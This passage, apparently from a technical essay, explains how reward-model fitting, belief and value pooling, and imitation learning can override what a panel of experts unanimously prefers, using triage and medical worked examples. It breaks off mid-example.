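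If everyone prefers an available option B to option A, a maximal lottery never includes A. Moving A's probability to B would make the lottery do at least as well against every opponent and strictly better against A, so the original lottery could not have been maximal.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to whole AI systems. Developers skip the reward model and train the system against versions of itself, aiming for one whose responses people prefer to any rival's at least half the time. Halpern and colleagues describe a theoretical argument for this method based on welfare, the average benefit to the people consulted. When people choose almost without error, the worst-case welfare shortfall of an unrestrained reward-model method, measured as a ratio, is at least about twice that of Nash learning. No method that uses only anonymous comparisons of this kind can guarantee a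 better ratio than Nash learning.

### How a unanimous preference can lose

Nothing so far has contradicted a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers A to B, A wins at least as often as B against every other option, and it beats B. A therefore has the higher Borda score, and an unrestricted fit ranks it higher.

Real reward models must also score responses that nobody has compared, so they are restricted to computing each score from features of the response, with parameters that all responses share. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of the features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that the best linear fit can rank B above A even though everyone prefers A to B. This can happen even when everyone has ranked every option and each person's own ranking follows a linear rule. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and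 all other convex losses, except those that are already at their lowest when all scores are equal.

The simplest illustration, from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), needs only one voter, three candidates and a limit on the size of the model's weights. Here the voter is a medic who gives need a weight of 0.5 and survival a weight of 1. The candidates are casualties X, Y and Z, and the table shows their features relative to Y's. The squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1.

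| Casualty | Need | Survival | Medic's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The medic ranks X first, Z second and Y last. The best fit has weights of about 0.998 for need and 0.055 for survival, and it ranks Z below Y. Since there is only one medic, this order contradicts everyone's ranking.

This happens because some of the casualties are much further apart than others. Z and Y are so alike that the limit on the weights keeps their scores within 0.14 of each other. Their comparison therefore adds between 0.62 and 0.77 to the loss whatever the weights are. X differs from each of them by at least seven times as much, so the weights can change the loss on the two comparisons with X far more. If we scale the medic's own weights to fit the limit, the total loss is 1.68. Moving almost all the weight to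 need raises the loss on Z and Y by 0.07 but lowers it on the other two comparisons by 0.40. Repeating a comparison many times has a similar effect to increasing the distance between the two casualties, because each copy adds to the loss.

Without the limit, the problem disappears. If we multiply the medic's weights by 100, the model ranks all three casualties correctly and the total loss falls below 0.01. But when people disagree, larger weights no longer solve the problem, because the disagreement itself acts as a limit. If two medics prefer one casualty and a third prefers the other, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.69. Beyond that, widening the gap adds more loss from the third medic's choice than it removes from the other two.

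Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen with four candidates and three voters. The next example adapts their construction to triage. Two medics always treat the casualty with the greatest need first, and the third always treats the one most likely to survive. Need and chance of survival are each scored out of 100.

| Casualty | Need | Survival | Rank for two medics | Rank for the third | Fitted score |
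|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 5 | 1st | 4th | 0.82 |
| 2 | 18 | 71 | 2nd | 3rd | 0.30 |
| 3 | 12 | 97 | 3rd | 1st | −0.04 |
| 4 | 10 | 95 | 4th | 2nd | 0 |

Casualty 3 has greater need and a better chance of survival than Casualty 4, so all three medics treat Casualty 3 first. The best linear fit to their 18 choices ranks Casualty 4 slightly higher. Its weights are about −0.006 per point of need and −0.015 per point of survival, so it counts both features against a casualty, which no medic does. It predicts that a medic would choose Casualty 3 only 49 percent of the time.

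The odd weights come from the contested pairs. Casualties 1 and 2 each beat Casualty 4 by two votes to one, so the model fits best when it scores them above Casualty 4 by similar margins. A rule based on need would make one margin ten times as large as the other, because Casualty 1 leads Casualty 4 by 80 points of need and Casualty 2 leads by only 8. Counting survival against a casualty fits the votes better, because Casualties 1 and 2 trail Casualty 4 on survival by 90 and 24 points. A small penalty for need brings the two margins closer still. The two casualties in the unanimous pair differ by only two points on each feature, so ranking them wrongly adds very little to the training loss.

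Averaging the medics' actual weights would give two thirds for need and one third for survival, which puts Casualty 3 above Casualty 4. Averaging weights this way always preserves unanimous preferences. The model could have learned these weights, but they fit the votes less well. The comparisons record which casualty won but not how strongly each medic preferred it, so fitting the model means inferring the size of each gap from how the votes split.

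### Richer models and better data

A more flexible reward model helps with any particular set of options, but no fixed amount of flexibility is enough for all of them. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the best-fitting polynomial of any fixed degree can reverse a unanimous preference. They prove the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, provided the parameters have suitable limits. Their construction uses more candidates for more flexible models, with four for a linear score and 112 for a polynomial of degree ten.

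Changing the data works better, at least in theory. If the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space equally and all have the same length, the best linear fit respects every unanimous preference, including those about options that nobody has compared, provided at least two people have different weights. Equal coverage and equal length both matter, since the fit can still violate a unanimous preference if the directions are covered equally but the lengths differ. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling each comparison before computing the loss. Covering the directions equally is harder and may require new data.

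Even with ideal data, the fit does not always agree with the majority, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If 51 percent of people have one set of weights and 49 percent have another, a rule that always follows the majority must adopt the first set entirely, then switch to the second if two percent of people change sides. A fit somewhere between the two sets seems more reasonable for a panel of equally qualified medics.

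Ge and colleagues prove that any linear ranking rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair must also sometimes violate unanimity. They construct a rule that avoids this problem. It fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the option with the most majority wins among those that a linear score could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This always works if each person's own ranking is linear, because any one of those rankings respects every unanimous preference.

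*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* drops that assumption and adds a separate correction, called slack, to each option's linear score. It finds the smallest total slack that makes every unanimous preference and every majority preference hold by a margin $\eta$. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them but never a unanimous preference. For $m$ options, the total slack needed is at most $\eta\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down, and some cases need at least half of that. The paper also points out a wrong value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which can be corrected without affecting the theorem.

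Slack does not help with a new response, because it has no correction of its own. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong, and developers would use only the linear part.

### Violations in real data

The same paper tested the methods on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people had ranked four of the system's statements. The researchers sampled 500 elections at a time, described each statement by 768 features from a fixed language model, and counted how often the fitted linear scores reversed the voters' preferences.

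| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% |

So violations also occur outside constructed examples. The standard loss reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, and most of those reversals were avoidable, since another linear score got them right. However, these figures cover only the comparisons used for fitting, so they do not show which method does better on new statements. Each election also had its own five voters, so some of the errors may come from features that describe the statements poorly rather than from the mechanism in the triage example.

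Developers of large reward models usually train the features together with the score, whereas the proofs and the Habermas test keep the features fixed. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but they have not proved it. None of these papers measures how often a large, fully trained reward model reverses a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical and offer them as a way to compare methods.

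Violations may also be less common in large models. If the number of features is at least one less than the number of options, a linear score can usually represent any ranking, and the fit then behaves like the harmless unrestricted fit. Large models have thousands of features, but they score far more responses than that. Also, when hundreds of people judge the same pair, they rarely all agree, so there are few unanimous preferences that the model could violate.

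The second reason does not apply to small panels. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters most when developers train a model on a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and treat each principle as a voter. A violation then means that a less helpful and more toxic response gets the higher reward. A triage machine fitted to a handful of experts and four or five attributes is in much the same position, because it has few features and many cases, and its experts will often agree. Its designers can at least list the choices the whole panel agreed on and check whether the fitted score reverses any of them.

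### The representative consumer

Economists encountered a version of this problem decades earlier. Many models of a national economy replace its millions of households with one "representative" consumer, whose purchases equal everyone's purchases combined. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argues that this consumer may prefer one situation to another even when everyone represented prefers the second. Kirman credits Michael Jerison with the first numerical example, in 1984.

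The disagreement can arise even if the representative's purchases match the total at all prices. In Kirman's illustration, two people with equal budgets face two sets of prices, and both are happier with what they buy at the second set. The representative, a single consistent shopper, would buy the same totals as the two people combined, but prefers the total bought at the first set. Economists infer the representative's preferences from the totals, which do not show who received what. A government that used the representative to choose between two policies could pick the one everybody likes less.

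Jerison (2006), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, found that the error can be large and can persist when people's tastes change slightly. In one example, when a price doubles, the actual consumers need 56 percent more income than the representative does to make up for it. But errors that large require a good that the representative buys more of when its price rises, which is rare. Jerison expects the errors in most models of whole economies to be small.

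The conditions that rule out such conflicts are demanding. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, notes that a representative consumer shares a planner's preferences if the planner keeps incomes distributed in the best way at all prices. Finding a consumer whose choices match the totals does not show that incomes are distributed this way. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a group has a representative whose preferences share the structure of its members' own only if the members' utilities are linear in what they receive and any trait on which people differ, such as risk aversion, enters as a separate added term. Few economists would describe real households that way, and the description also does not fit a medic whose risk aversion changes how she weighs every other feature of a case.

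## Averaging beliefs and values separately

A reward model learns from choices, which do not show whether people disagree about the facts or about what matters. A designer could instead ask each expert how likely each outcome is and how good it would be. The machine would then average the likelihoods and the ratings separately and use those averages to work out the best option.

It would do this using expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A consistent decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected utility.

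### Two doctors who agree to operate

Suppose two doctors must decide whether to operate on a patient who may be bleeding internally. They agree on what the operation would do. If he is bleeding, it would save his life but use up the blood store. If he is not, it would repair his damaged knee without using any blood, but tie up the only operating theatre for hours. Doctor 1 cares more about his life than the blood store, and more about the theatre than his knee. Doctor 2 has the opposite priorities.

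| | Probability of bleeding | Value of operating over waiting, if bleeding | Value of operating over waiting, if not | Expected value of operating over waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 0.9 | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| Doctor 2 | 0.1 | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Doctor 1's total is $0.9\times1-0.1\times5=0.4$, and Doctor 2's is also 0.4, with the terms reversed. Both would operate, but a machine that uses their average belief and average values would wait. It would still wait if the probabilities were pooled differently, because the averaged value is −2 whether or not the patient is bleeding.

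Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the same values for two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is at least 85 percent sure of winning. They add that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a similar case in 1968, in which averaging beliefs and values separately gives an answer that every expert on a panel rejects. Raiffa thought the averaged answer was correct.

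One reason to side with Raiffa is that a scan would end the doctors' agreement to operate. If it showed bleeding, Doctor 2 would want to wait, and if it showed none, Doctor 1 would. They also could not both want to operate if they shared the same probability of bleeding, since Doctor 1 needs it to be above five in six and Doctor 2 needs it to be below one in six.

### Harsanyi's theorem

If the doctors did share a probability, averaging their values would never overrule them. This follows from the exact form of Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns lotteries, or options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone accepts. Suppose that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility for any outcome $x$ must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus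 a constant:

$$u_0(x)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)+c$$

The proof first shows that the group's score for a lottery can depend only on the members' scores, because if each member scores two lotteries equally, the group must too. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, the combined lottery's score is halfway between their scores, for each member and for the group. Other odds shift the score proportionally, and only a weighted sum of the members' scores plus a constant fits all such mixtures. Dietrich (2021) notes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that the weights could be negative unless the group must also respect its members' shared preferences, not just their shared indifference.

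*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) tries to recover a population's average utility from pairwise comparisons, and cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify this training target. But people who compare two pieces of medical advice may disagree about the facts as well as about values. A doctor's utility for the advice to operate already includes her estimate of the chance of bleeding. Both doctors rate this advice 0.4 above the advice to wait, so the difference in average utility is also 0.4, and a model that matched the average would recommend operating. Harsanyi's theorem does not support that recommendation, because the doctors assign different probabilities to bleeding.

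### Why no rule can always respect agreement

The conflict also arises with procedures other than simple averaging. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered every procedure that derives the group's beliefs only from the members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They required the procedure to keep any belief that all members share and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. They proved that the group's beliefs must then always be those of one fixed member.

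To see why, suppose both doctors give full recovery a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. They assign different utilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, to survival with a disability, and different probabilities, $p_1$ and $p_2$, to bleeding. If the group must respect their agreement about every possible option, Harsanyi's reasoning applies to all options, not just lotteries. The group's score for any option is then a weighted average of the doctors' scores, with a fixed weight $w$ for Doctor 1.

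Consider three options:

- Full recovery if the patient is bleeding and death if not. The doctors score this $p_1$ and $p_2$, so the group's probability of bleeding must be $wp_1+(1-w)p_2$.
- Disability for certain. The doctors score this $u_1$ and $u_2$, so the group's utility for disability must be $wu_1+(1-w)u_2$.
- Disability if the patient is bleeding and death if not. The doctors score this $p_1u_1$ and $p_2u_2$. The group must average these two products, but to be consistent it must also multiply its own probability by its own utility.

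The difference between the two results for the last option is

$$w(1-w)(p_1-p_2)(u_1-u_2).$$

This is the covariance that made the economists' average GDP estimates inconsistent. It is zero only if the doctors agree on the probability, agree on the utility, or one of them has all the weight. If Doctor 1 has a probability of 0.9 and a utility of 0.8, Doctor 2 has 0.1 and 0.2, and their weights are equal, the average of the products is 0.37 but the product of the averages is 0.25.

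Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that two people who differ in both beliefs and values have no compromise of this kind except to adopt one person's views. Mongin's theorem of 1995 covers larger groups whose members, like the group itself, satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. If the members' views are diverse enough and the group must follow every strict preference that all of them share, it has to copy its beliefs or its values from one member. If the group must also prefer an option whenever some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent, no rule can meet all these conditions.

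These theorems require the group to rank every conceivable option, including strange ones such as one where the patient dies if he is not bleeding. A machine with a narrow task might never face a conflict. It could also avoid the conflict by averaging the doctors' final scores, which gives +0.4 and leads it to operate. But then each doctor's values count most in the situation she expects. Doctor 1's values get nine times as much weight as Doctor 2's if the patient is bleeding, and one ninth as much if he is not.

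Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, see some merit in weights that vary with the situation. But the group may then have no probabilities of its own. If someone asked why the machine had operated, its designers could not point to an estimate of the chance of bleeding.

### Spurious unanimity

Mongin says that most writers on these theorems would rather give up unanimity than consistency, and he offers a more direct argument for doing so. A preference alone gives an outside observer no reason to act, so an observer who wants to follow the doctors must rely on their reasons. Doctor 1 would operate because he thinks the patient is probably bleeding and the patient's life matters more than the blood. Doctor 2 thinks the patient is probably not bleeding, and would keep the blood if he were. Each thinks the other is wrong about both the facts and the values,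 and both would operate because the two disagreements happen to cancel out.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. As in the example of the bridge to a richer neighbour, such unanimity gives an observer no reason to do the opposite either. The observer needs a further principle to choose between the doctors' reasons. Averaging could be that principle, but it needs its own defence.

Spurious agreement can arise from smaller differences than the doctors'. Suppose one doctor puts the chance of bleeding at 30 percent and another at 20 percent, and they rank two outcomes in opposite orders. A gamble gives the first doctor's preferred outcome if the patient is bleeding, a wheel with a one-in-three chance of red comes up red, or both. Otherwise it gives the second doctor's preferred outcome. The first doctor thinks the gamble has about a 53 percent chance of giving the first outcome, and the second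 doctor thinks the chance is about 47 percent, so both prefer it to the same gamble with the outcomes swapped. Mongin shows that under Savage's axioms any difference in beliefs, together with one opposite ranking of outcomes, produces infinitely many such cases.

Mongin extends the argument to cases where everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose it is certain that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants the first effect and tolerates the second, and the other does the reverse. Mongin thinks even their shared support for the bridge gives the funder no reason to build it. This goes too far, because most bargains have the same structure. Both groups know what they will get and prefer it to having no bridge, whereas one of the doctors is certain to be disappointed by the facts.

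Defenders of unanimity object that the line between facts and values is conventional. Mongin and Pivato attribute this argument to Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, who point out that every supposedly final outcome is itself a set of uncertain prospects. "The operation saves his life", for example, covers many possible futures, and the value Doctor 1 puts on it depends on how likely she thinks each is. If we ignore agreement that rests on different beliefs, we should arguably ignore agreement about outcomes too. The line is hard to draw in general, but a dispute that a scan could settle is factual wherever we draw it.

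### A weaker unanimity condition

Gilboa and colleagues propose to respect unanimity only where beliefs don't conflict. Under their condition, if all members agree on the probability of every outcome of both options and are all indifferent between the two options, the group must be indifferent too. The condition doesn't apply to operating on the patient, because the doctors disagree about how likely each outcome of the operation is.

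They prove that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities and its utilities are a linear combination of the members' utilities. The result about probabilities is surprising, since the condition is only about preferences. The proof starts with an event that every member considers 50 percent likely and two outcomes, one of which the group prefers. One bet gives the first outcome if the event happens and the second if it doesn't, and another bet swaps the outcomes. Every member is indifferent between the bets, so the group must be too, which is possible only if it also considers the event 50 percent likely. The rest of the proof extends this from even chances to all probabilities.

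Gilboa and colleagues had a political reason to look for such a result. If nobody can combine a society's beliefs and values, a government that narrowly won an election might feel free to ignore the minority.

Their condition can still give the wrong result when people have private information. Mongin and Pivato imagine that Alice and Bob bet together on a card from a deck with one joker. Alice privately learns that the card is not from a black suit, and Bob privately learns that it is not from a red suit. Each now sees a 96 percent chance that the card is an ordinary one, so both would bet on that. Because they agree on the probabilities, the condition applies and the group must also bet on an ordinary card, even though their combined information proves that the card is the joker.

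One could reply that the condition is meant for people's opinions before they receive private evidence. Mongin and Pivato answer that this distinction is partly conventional, because almost any opinion that matters in practice rests on some evidence. As in Mongin's urn example, a panel of doctors can reduce the problem by first sharing what they have observed.

Dietrich raises a different objection, that people may agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Some Britons might believe that Brexit would harm the economy because government advisers said so and can be trusted. Others might believe it because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. The two groups agree about the economy but disagree about what the advisers said and whether to trust them. Dietrich would therefore require the group to respect unanimity only when its members agree on the probability of everything.

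### Linear and geometric pooling

The condition that Gilboa and colleagues propose leads to linear pooling, which is the ordinary weighted average of probabilities. Its main rival is geometric pooling, which multiplies the members' probabilities for each possible state of the world, after raising each to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a state $s$ and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1,

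$$P_{\text{lin}}(s)=\sum_i w_iP_i(s),\qquad P_{\text{geo}}(s)=\frac{\prod_i P_i(s)^{w_i}}{\sum_t\prod_i P_i(t)^{w_i}},$$

where $t$ runs over all the states.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains that, if there are at least three states, linear pooling is the only method that both keeps unanimous opinions and bases the pooled probability of each event only on the members' probabilities for that event. The second property makes linear pooling hard to manipulate, since nobody can change the pooled probability of bleeding by adding other questions to the agenda.

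Geometric pooling handles new evidence better. Dietrich shows this with a version of the duel in which the second man may have a better weapon, which would guarantee that he wins. The group's averaged values favour the duel only if the first man has more than an 80 percent chance of winning. The men then learn that their weapons are equal.

| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed | First man's chance of winning, once the weapons prove equal |
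|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man's belief | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Second man's belief | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Geometric pool | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

If the group pools linearly and then updates on the news, it gets 0.83 and favours the duel. If each man updates first, the linear pool of 0.94 and 0.50 is 0.72, and the group opposes the duel. The geometric pool is about 0.805 in either order. Before rescaling, new evidence multiplies everyone's probability for a state by the same factor, and because the weights add up to 1, it multiplies the geometric average by that factor too.

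Dietrich proves that a group must pool beliefs geometrically and values linearly if it updates correctly on shared evidence, respects unanimity in his narrow sense, and responds smoothly to its members' views.

Linear pooling can give consistent results if the weights change. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, discuss a theorem of Raiffa's by which each person's new weight must be proportional to the old weight times the probability that the person had given to what the group has learned. The first man had given equal weapons a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3, so the first man's weight rises from one half to three quarters, and the linear pool becomes 0.83 in either order. Elkin and Pettigrew find this shift natural, since the first man has just made the better prediction. It is reasonable for factual questions, but it would be a problem if the equal weights were meant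 to give each expert an equal say.

Linear pooling can also make events correlated when every expert considers them independent. Suppose one doctor gives both bleeding and infection a probability of 0.9, another gives both 0.1, and each thinks the two are independent. The linear pool gives each problem a probability of 0.5, but gives both together 0.41 rather than the 0.25 that independence would imply. A machine using the pool would therefore raise its estimate of bleeding from 50 to 82 percent after finding an infection, although neither doctor would change their own estimate.

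Geometric pooling over the four combinations gives 0.25 to each, so it preserves independence here. It does not do so in general, and its results also depend on how finely the designer divides the states. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two people agree that the chance of no rain is 50 percent. One gives heavy rain one sixth and light rain one third, and the other reverses these figures. If the designer pools only "rain" and "no rain", the pooled chance of no rain is 50 percent. If the designer pools all three states, it rises to about 51.5 percent, because disagreement about the kind of rain lowers the geometric averages for both kinds.

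Another problem is that one member who gives a state zero probability rules it out for the whole group. This gives the right answer for Alice and Bob, who together rule out everything but the joker, but it is dangerous if one doctor is wrongly certain.

Neither linear nor geometric pooling is suited to independent private evidence. Suppose two doctors start at even odds, run separate tests and each arrive at 90 percent for bleeding. Both methods give 90 percent, although two independent positive tests should be more convincing than one. Dietrich and List recommend instead multiplying the probabilities without taking a root and then rescaling, which gives $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 99 percent. If both doctors had read the same test, 90 percent would be right. Before choosing a method, a designer therefore needs to know whether the experts' opinions rest on the same evidence.

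### Mistaking a belief for an attitude to risk

Designers often have to infer beliefs and values from a record of choices alone. Doctor 1's decision to operate fits a probability of 0.9 and values of +1 and −5. It fits a probability of 0.5 and values of +1.8 and −1 equally well, because multiplying each value by its probability gives 0.9 and −0.5 in both cases. Doctor 2's decision likewise fits a probability of 0.5 and values of −1 and +1.8.

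If a designer assumes that both doctors consider bleeding 50 percent likely, their values will therefore average +0.4 in either situation, and the machine will operate. If the designer instead asks the doctors for their probabilities, the average will be −2 and the machine will wait. The record of choices does not show which approach is right. Dietrich notes that choices alone do not reveal beliefs unless one assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world.

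The same ambiguity affects measured attributes such as risk aversion. Suppose a probe offers a choice between stabilizing a patient, which gives him five more years for certain, and operating, which gives him 20 years if he survives and none if he dies. Two medics choose to stabilize him. Medic A thinks he has a 60 percent chance of surviving the operation, so she gives up an average of 12 years for a certain five and is clearly averse to risk. Medic B puts his chance at 20 percent, which makes the operation worth only four years on average, so she would choose to stabilize him even if she were indifferent to risk.

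If the scoring labels both choices risk-averse, the two medics get the same profile. But if the next patient is known to have a 60 percent chance of survival, Medic A may well stabilize him, while Medic B will operate if she only counts expected years. A machine that follows the profile will be too cautious for Medic B, and averaging her profile with others will also make the pooled policy more cautious.

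Probes can reduce this problem by stating the odds of survival or asking medics to estimate them. Stating the odds works only if the medics believe them, so it is safer to ask for their estimates as well. Those estimates also show which differences more evidence could remove. If hospital records show that 60 percent of such patients survive the operation, Medic B has a reason to change her choice, but Medic A does not.

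## Pooling decisions made in sequence

When later choices depend on earlier ones, pooling experts' sensible plans can produce a plan that fails, even when the experts agree about the facts and the goal.

### Averaging actions

Suppose two drivers are teaching a car to get past a tree that has fallen in the middle of the road. One steers 10 degrees left and the other 10 degrees right. The average is straight ahead, into the tree. The safe steering angles do not meet the convexity condition because they lie in two separate ranges, and the average falls between them.

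A designer can cause this crash without choosing to average anything. Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a model to predict an expert's action from the situation, usually by minimizing the squared error. If the recorded actions $a$ have mean $\bar a$, the expected error of a prediction $x$ is

$$E\left[(a-x)^2\right]=\operatorname{var}(a)+(x-\bar a)^2.$$

Only the second term depends on $x$, and it is smallest when $x$ is the mean. Steering straight ahead differs from each driver by 10 degrees, for an average squared error of 100. Copying one driver exactly gives a squared error of 0 on that driver's half of the data and 400 on the other half, for an average of 200.

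In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this on four simulated navigation tasks with several valid routes and on a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. The model trained to minimize squared error failed every time on all five tasks. On the tissue task, another model learned only one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85 percent of the time, so ignoring half of the demonstrations worked much better than averaging them.

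Newer models can keep both options. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) explains how one type, flow matching, does so. The model starts from a random point and moves it in small steps until it becomes an action. It is trained on points along the straight lines between random starts and recorded actions, and learns the average direction of travel at each point. With the two drivers, points that start on the left move to 10 degrees left, and points that start on the right move to 10 degrees right. Training still uses squared error, but it averages directions of travel instead of final actions.

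Diffusion models also turn random noise into actions. In *Diffusion-2BC*, Machado and Antonelo (2026) trained one for driving, where a car may turn either way at an intersection. On a separate test with several valid answers, the diffusion model's error was 85 percent lower than that of a model trained only on squared error.

These models can still produce actions that lie between the valid ones. A smooth model cannot jump from left to right between two neighbouring starting points, so some starting points may lead to the tree. On two tasks with 16 valid routes each, one of Datres and colleagues' flow models learned all or nearly all of the routes but succeeded less than half the time. Jia and colleagues reduce the randomness where only one action makes sense and keep it at junctions, which also makes the model faster.

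Averaging actions seems to rarely cause problems on standard robot tests. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow models with squared-error models of the same design on 28 benchmarks and found little difference on most of them. Replacing a flow model's action with the average of 64 samples lowered success only from 97 to 95 percent on one task and from 80 to 76 percent on another. Pan and colleagues suggest that the observations are so detailed that the data rarely contain conflicting actions for nearly the same situation. These results are less reassuring for triage, because a designer who gives the same probes to medics with different decision styles will collect such conflicting actions.

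### Mixing people step by step

A model that can go either way round the tree may still fail when several choices belong together. Suppose two patients each need two turns of care, but there is time for only two turns in total. Medic A gives both turns to Patient 1 and Medic B gives both to Patient 2, so each medic saves one person. A machine that copies the overall 50/50 split without remembering its last turn produces these sequences:

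| First turn | Second turn | Medics' records | Copy without memory | Copy that remembers the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | Patient 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Patient 1 | Patient 2 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Patient 2 | Patient 1 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Patient 2 | Patient 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The copy without memory gives each patient the right share of turns on average, but half the time it splits the turns between the patients and saves nobody. If each patient needed four turns and there were only four, it would save someone one time in eight. Profiles that record each attribute separately have the same fault.

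The copy with memory avoids this because everyone in the records who treated Patient 1 first also treated Patient 1 second. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this works in general. Game theorists distinguish a mixed strategy, in which a player picks a complete plan at random at the start, from a behaviour strategy, in which she makes a separate random choice at each decision. Tossing a coin to choose a medic and then following her throughout is a mixed strategy. Kuhn showed that if a player never forgets what she has seen and done, every mixed strategy has a matching behaviour strategy that leads to each course of events with the same probability, whatever the other players do.

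The matching strategy weights each medic at every step by how likely her plan was to lead there. Suppose Medic A gives each turn to Patient 1 with 90 percent probability, and Medic B with 10 percent. If Patient 1 gets the first turn, Medic A's weight rises from 50 to 90 percent. Patient 1 should then get the second turn with a probability of $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, instead of the 0.5 that equal weights would give.

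The machine does not need a separate memory when it can see the necessary information in the present situation, such as a bandage on the first patient. *Chronos* (2026) states formally that copying from the present observation works only if that observation contains everything the expert's decision depends on. The records must also keep each medic's steps together, because no one could tell from a shuffled log of single turns that a medic had finished what she started.

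*Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (Petitbois, Portelas and colleagues, 2025) tested the problem in a maze. Fifty recorded runs took a left-hand route and fifty a right-hand one, and the two routes met in the centre before separating again. The score measured how far each model's mix of routes differed from the recorded mix, from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. A model that chose afresh at the centre would score 1. Ordinary behavioural cloning scored 1.4, partly because it often failed to reach the goal. Three methods that model the spread of actions at each step scored between 0.10 and 0.64. Some of them therefore kept the routes separate fairly well, perhaps because a run's exact position in the centre still indicated which route it had taken.

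The team's own method did best, at 0.04. It gives the model a code for one recorded run and keeps that code fixed throughout, much like a mixed strategy. But the method is fragile when events depart from the recording. On a second set of maze runs, its success rate fell from 100 to 45 percent when the starting position varied slightly.

Remembering the past can also make a policy worse. *Workspace Models* (2026) describes robots that learn just to repeat their previous action, because the demonstrator usually did. A triage machine with this habit might keep treating a patient who has died. On tasks that do not require memory, a robot policy in *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) that used 120 past steps did much worse than policies that used 16 or none. *BPP* (2026) attributes such failures to histories that the training data did not cover. To address this, it shows the model only a few key moments,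 such as when the robot grasped an object, which raised success rates in real-world tests by up to 70 percent. A policy for the two medics would need to remember only who had the first turn.

### Averaging patience

People who plan ahead can also disagree about how much the future matters. A discount factor is the weight a person gives to a benefit one period away, compared with the same benefit now. Suppose two planners with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 control a single dose of a drug. The dose can do 10 units of good one period from now or 13.5 units two periods from now. The machine averages the planners' weights for each period.

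| | Weights for now, one period and two periods | Value today of 10 in one period | Value today of 13.5 in two periods | One period later: 10 now | One period later: 13.5 next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient planner | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 10 | 6.8 |
| Patient planner | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10 | 12.2 |
| Average | 1, 0.7, 0.53 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 10 | 9.5 |

The machine plans to wait for the 13.5 but takes the 10 when it becomes available. Neither planner would reverse like this, since the impatient one always prefers the 10 and the patient one always prefers to wait.

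The reversal happens because the average of the squared discount factors, 0.53, exceeds the square of their average, 0.49, by the variance of the factors. The average weight falls to 70 percent of its previous value in the first period, to 76 percent in the second, and to almost 90 percent in later periods, because the impatient planner soon gives the future almost no weight. The machine is therefore always more patient about distant choices than about immediate ones, which economists call present bias.

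A designer could instead give the machine a constant discount factor of 0.7. Its plans would then be consistent, but they could violate unanimity. Consider a change that brings 48 more units of good now, 140 fewer in one period and 100 more in two periods:

| Discount factor | Value of the change |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 − 70 + 25 = +3 |
| 0.9 | 48 − 126 + 81 = +3 |
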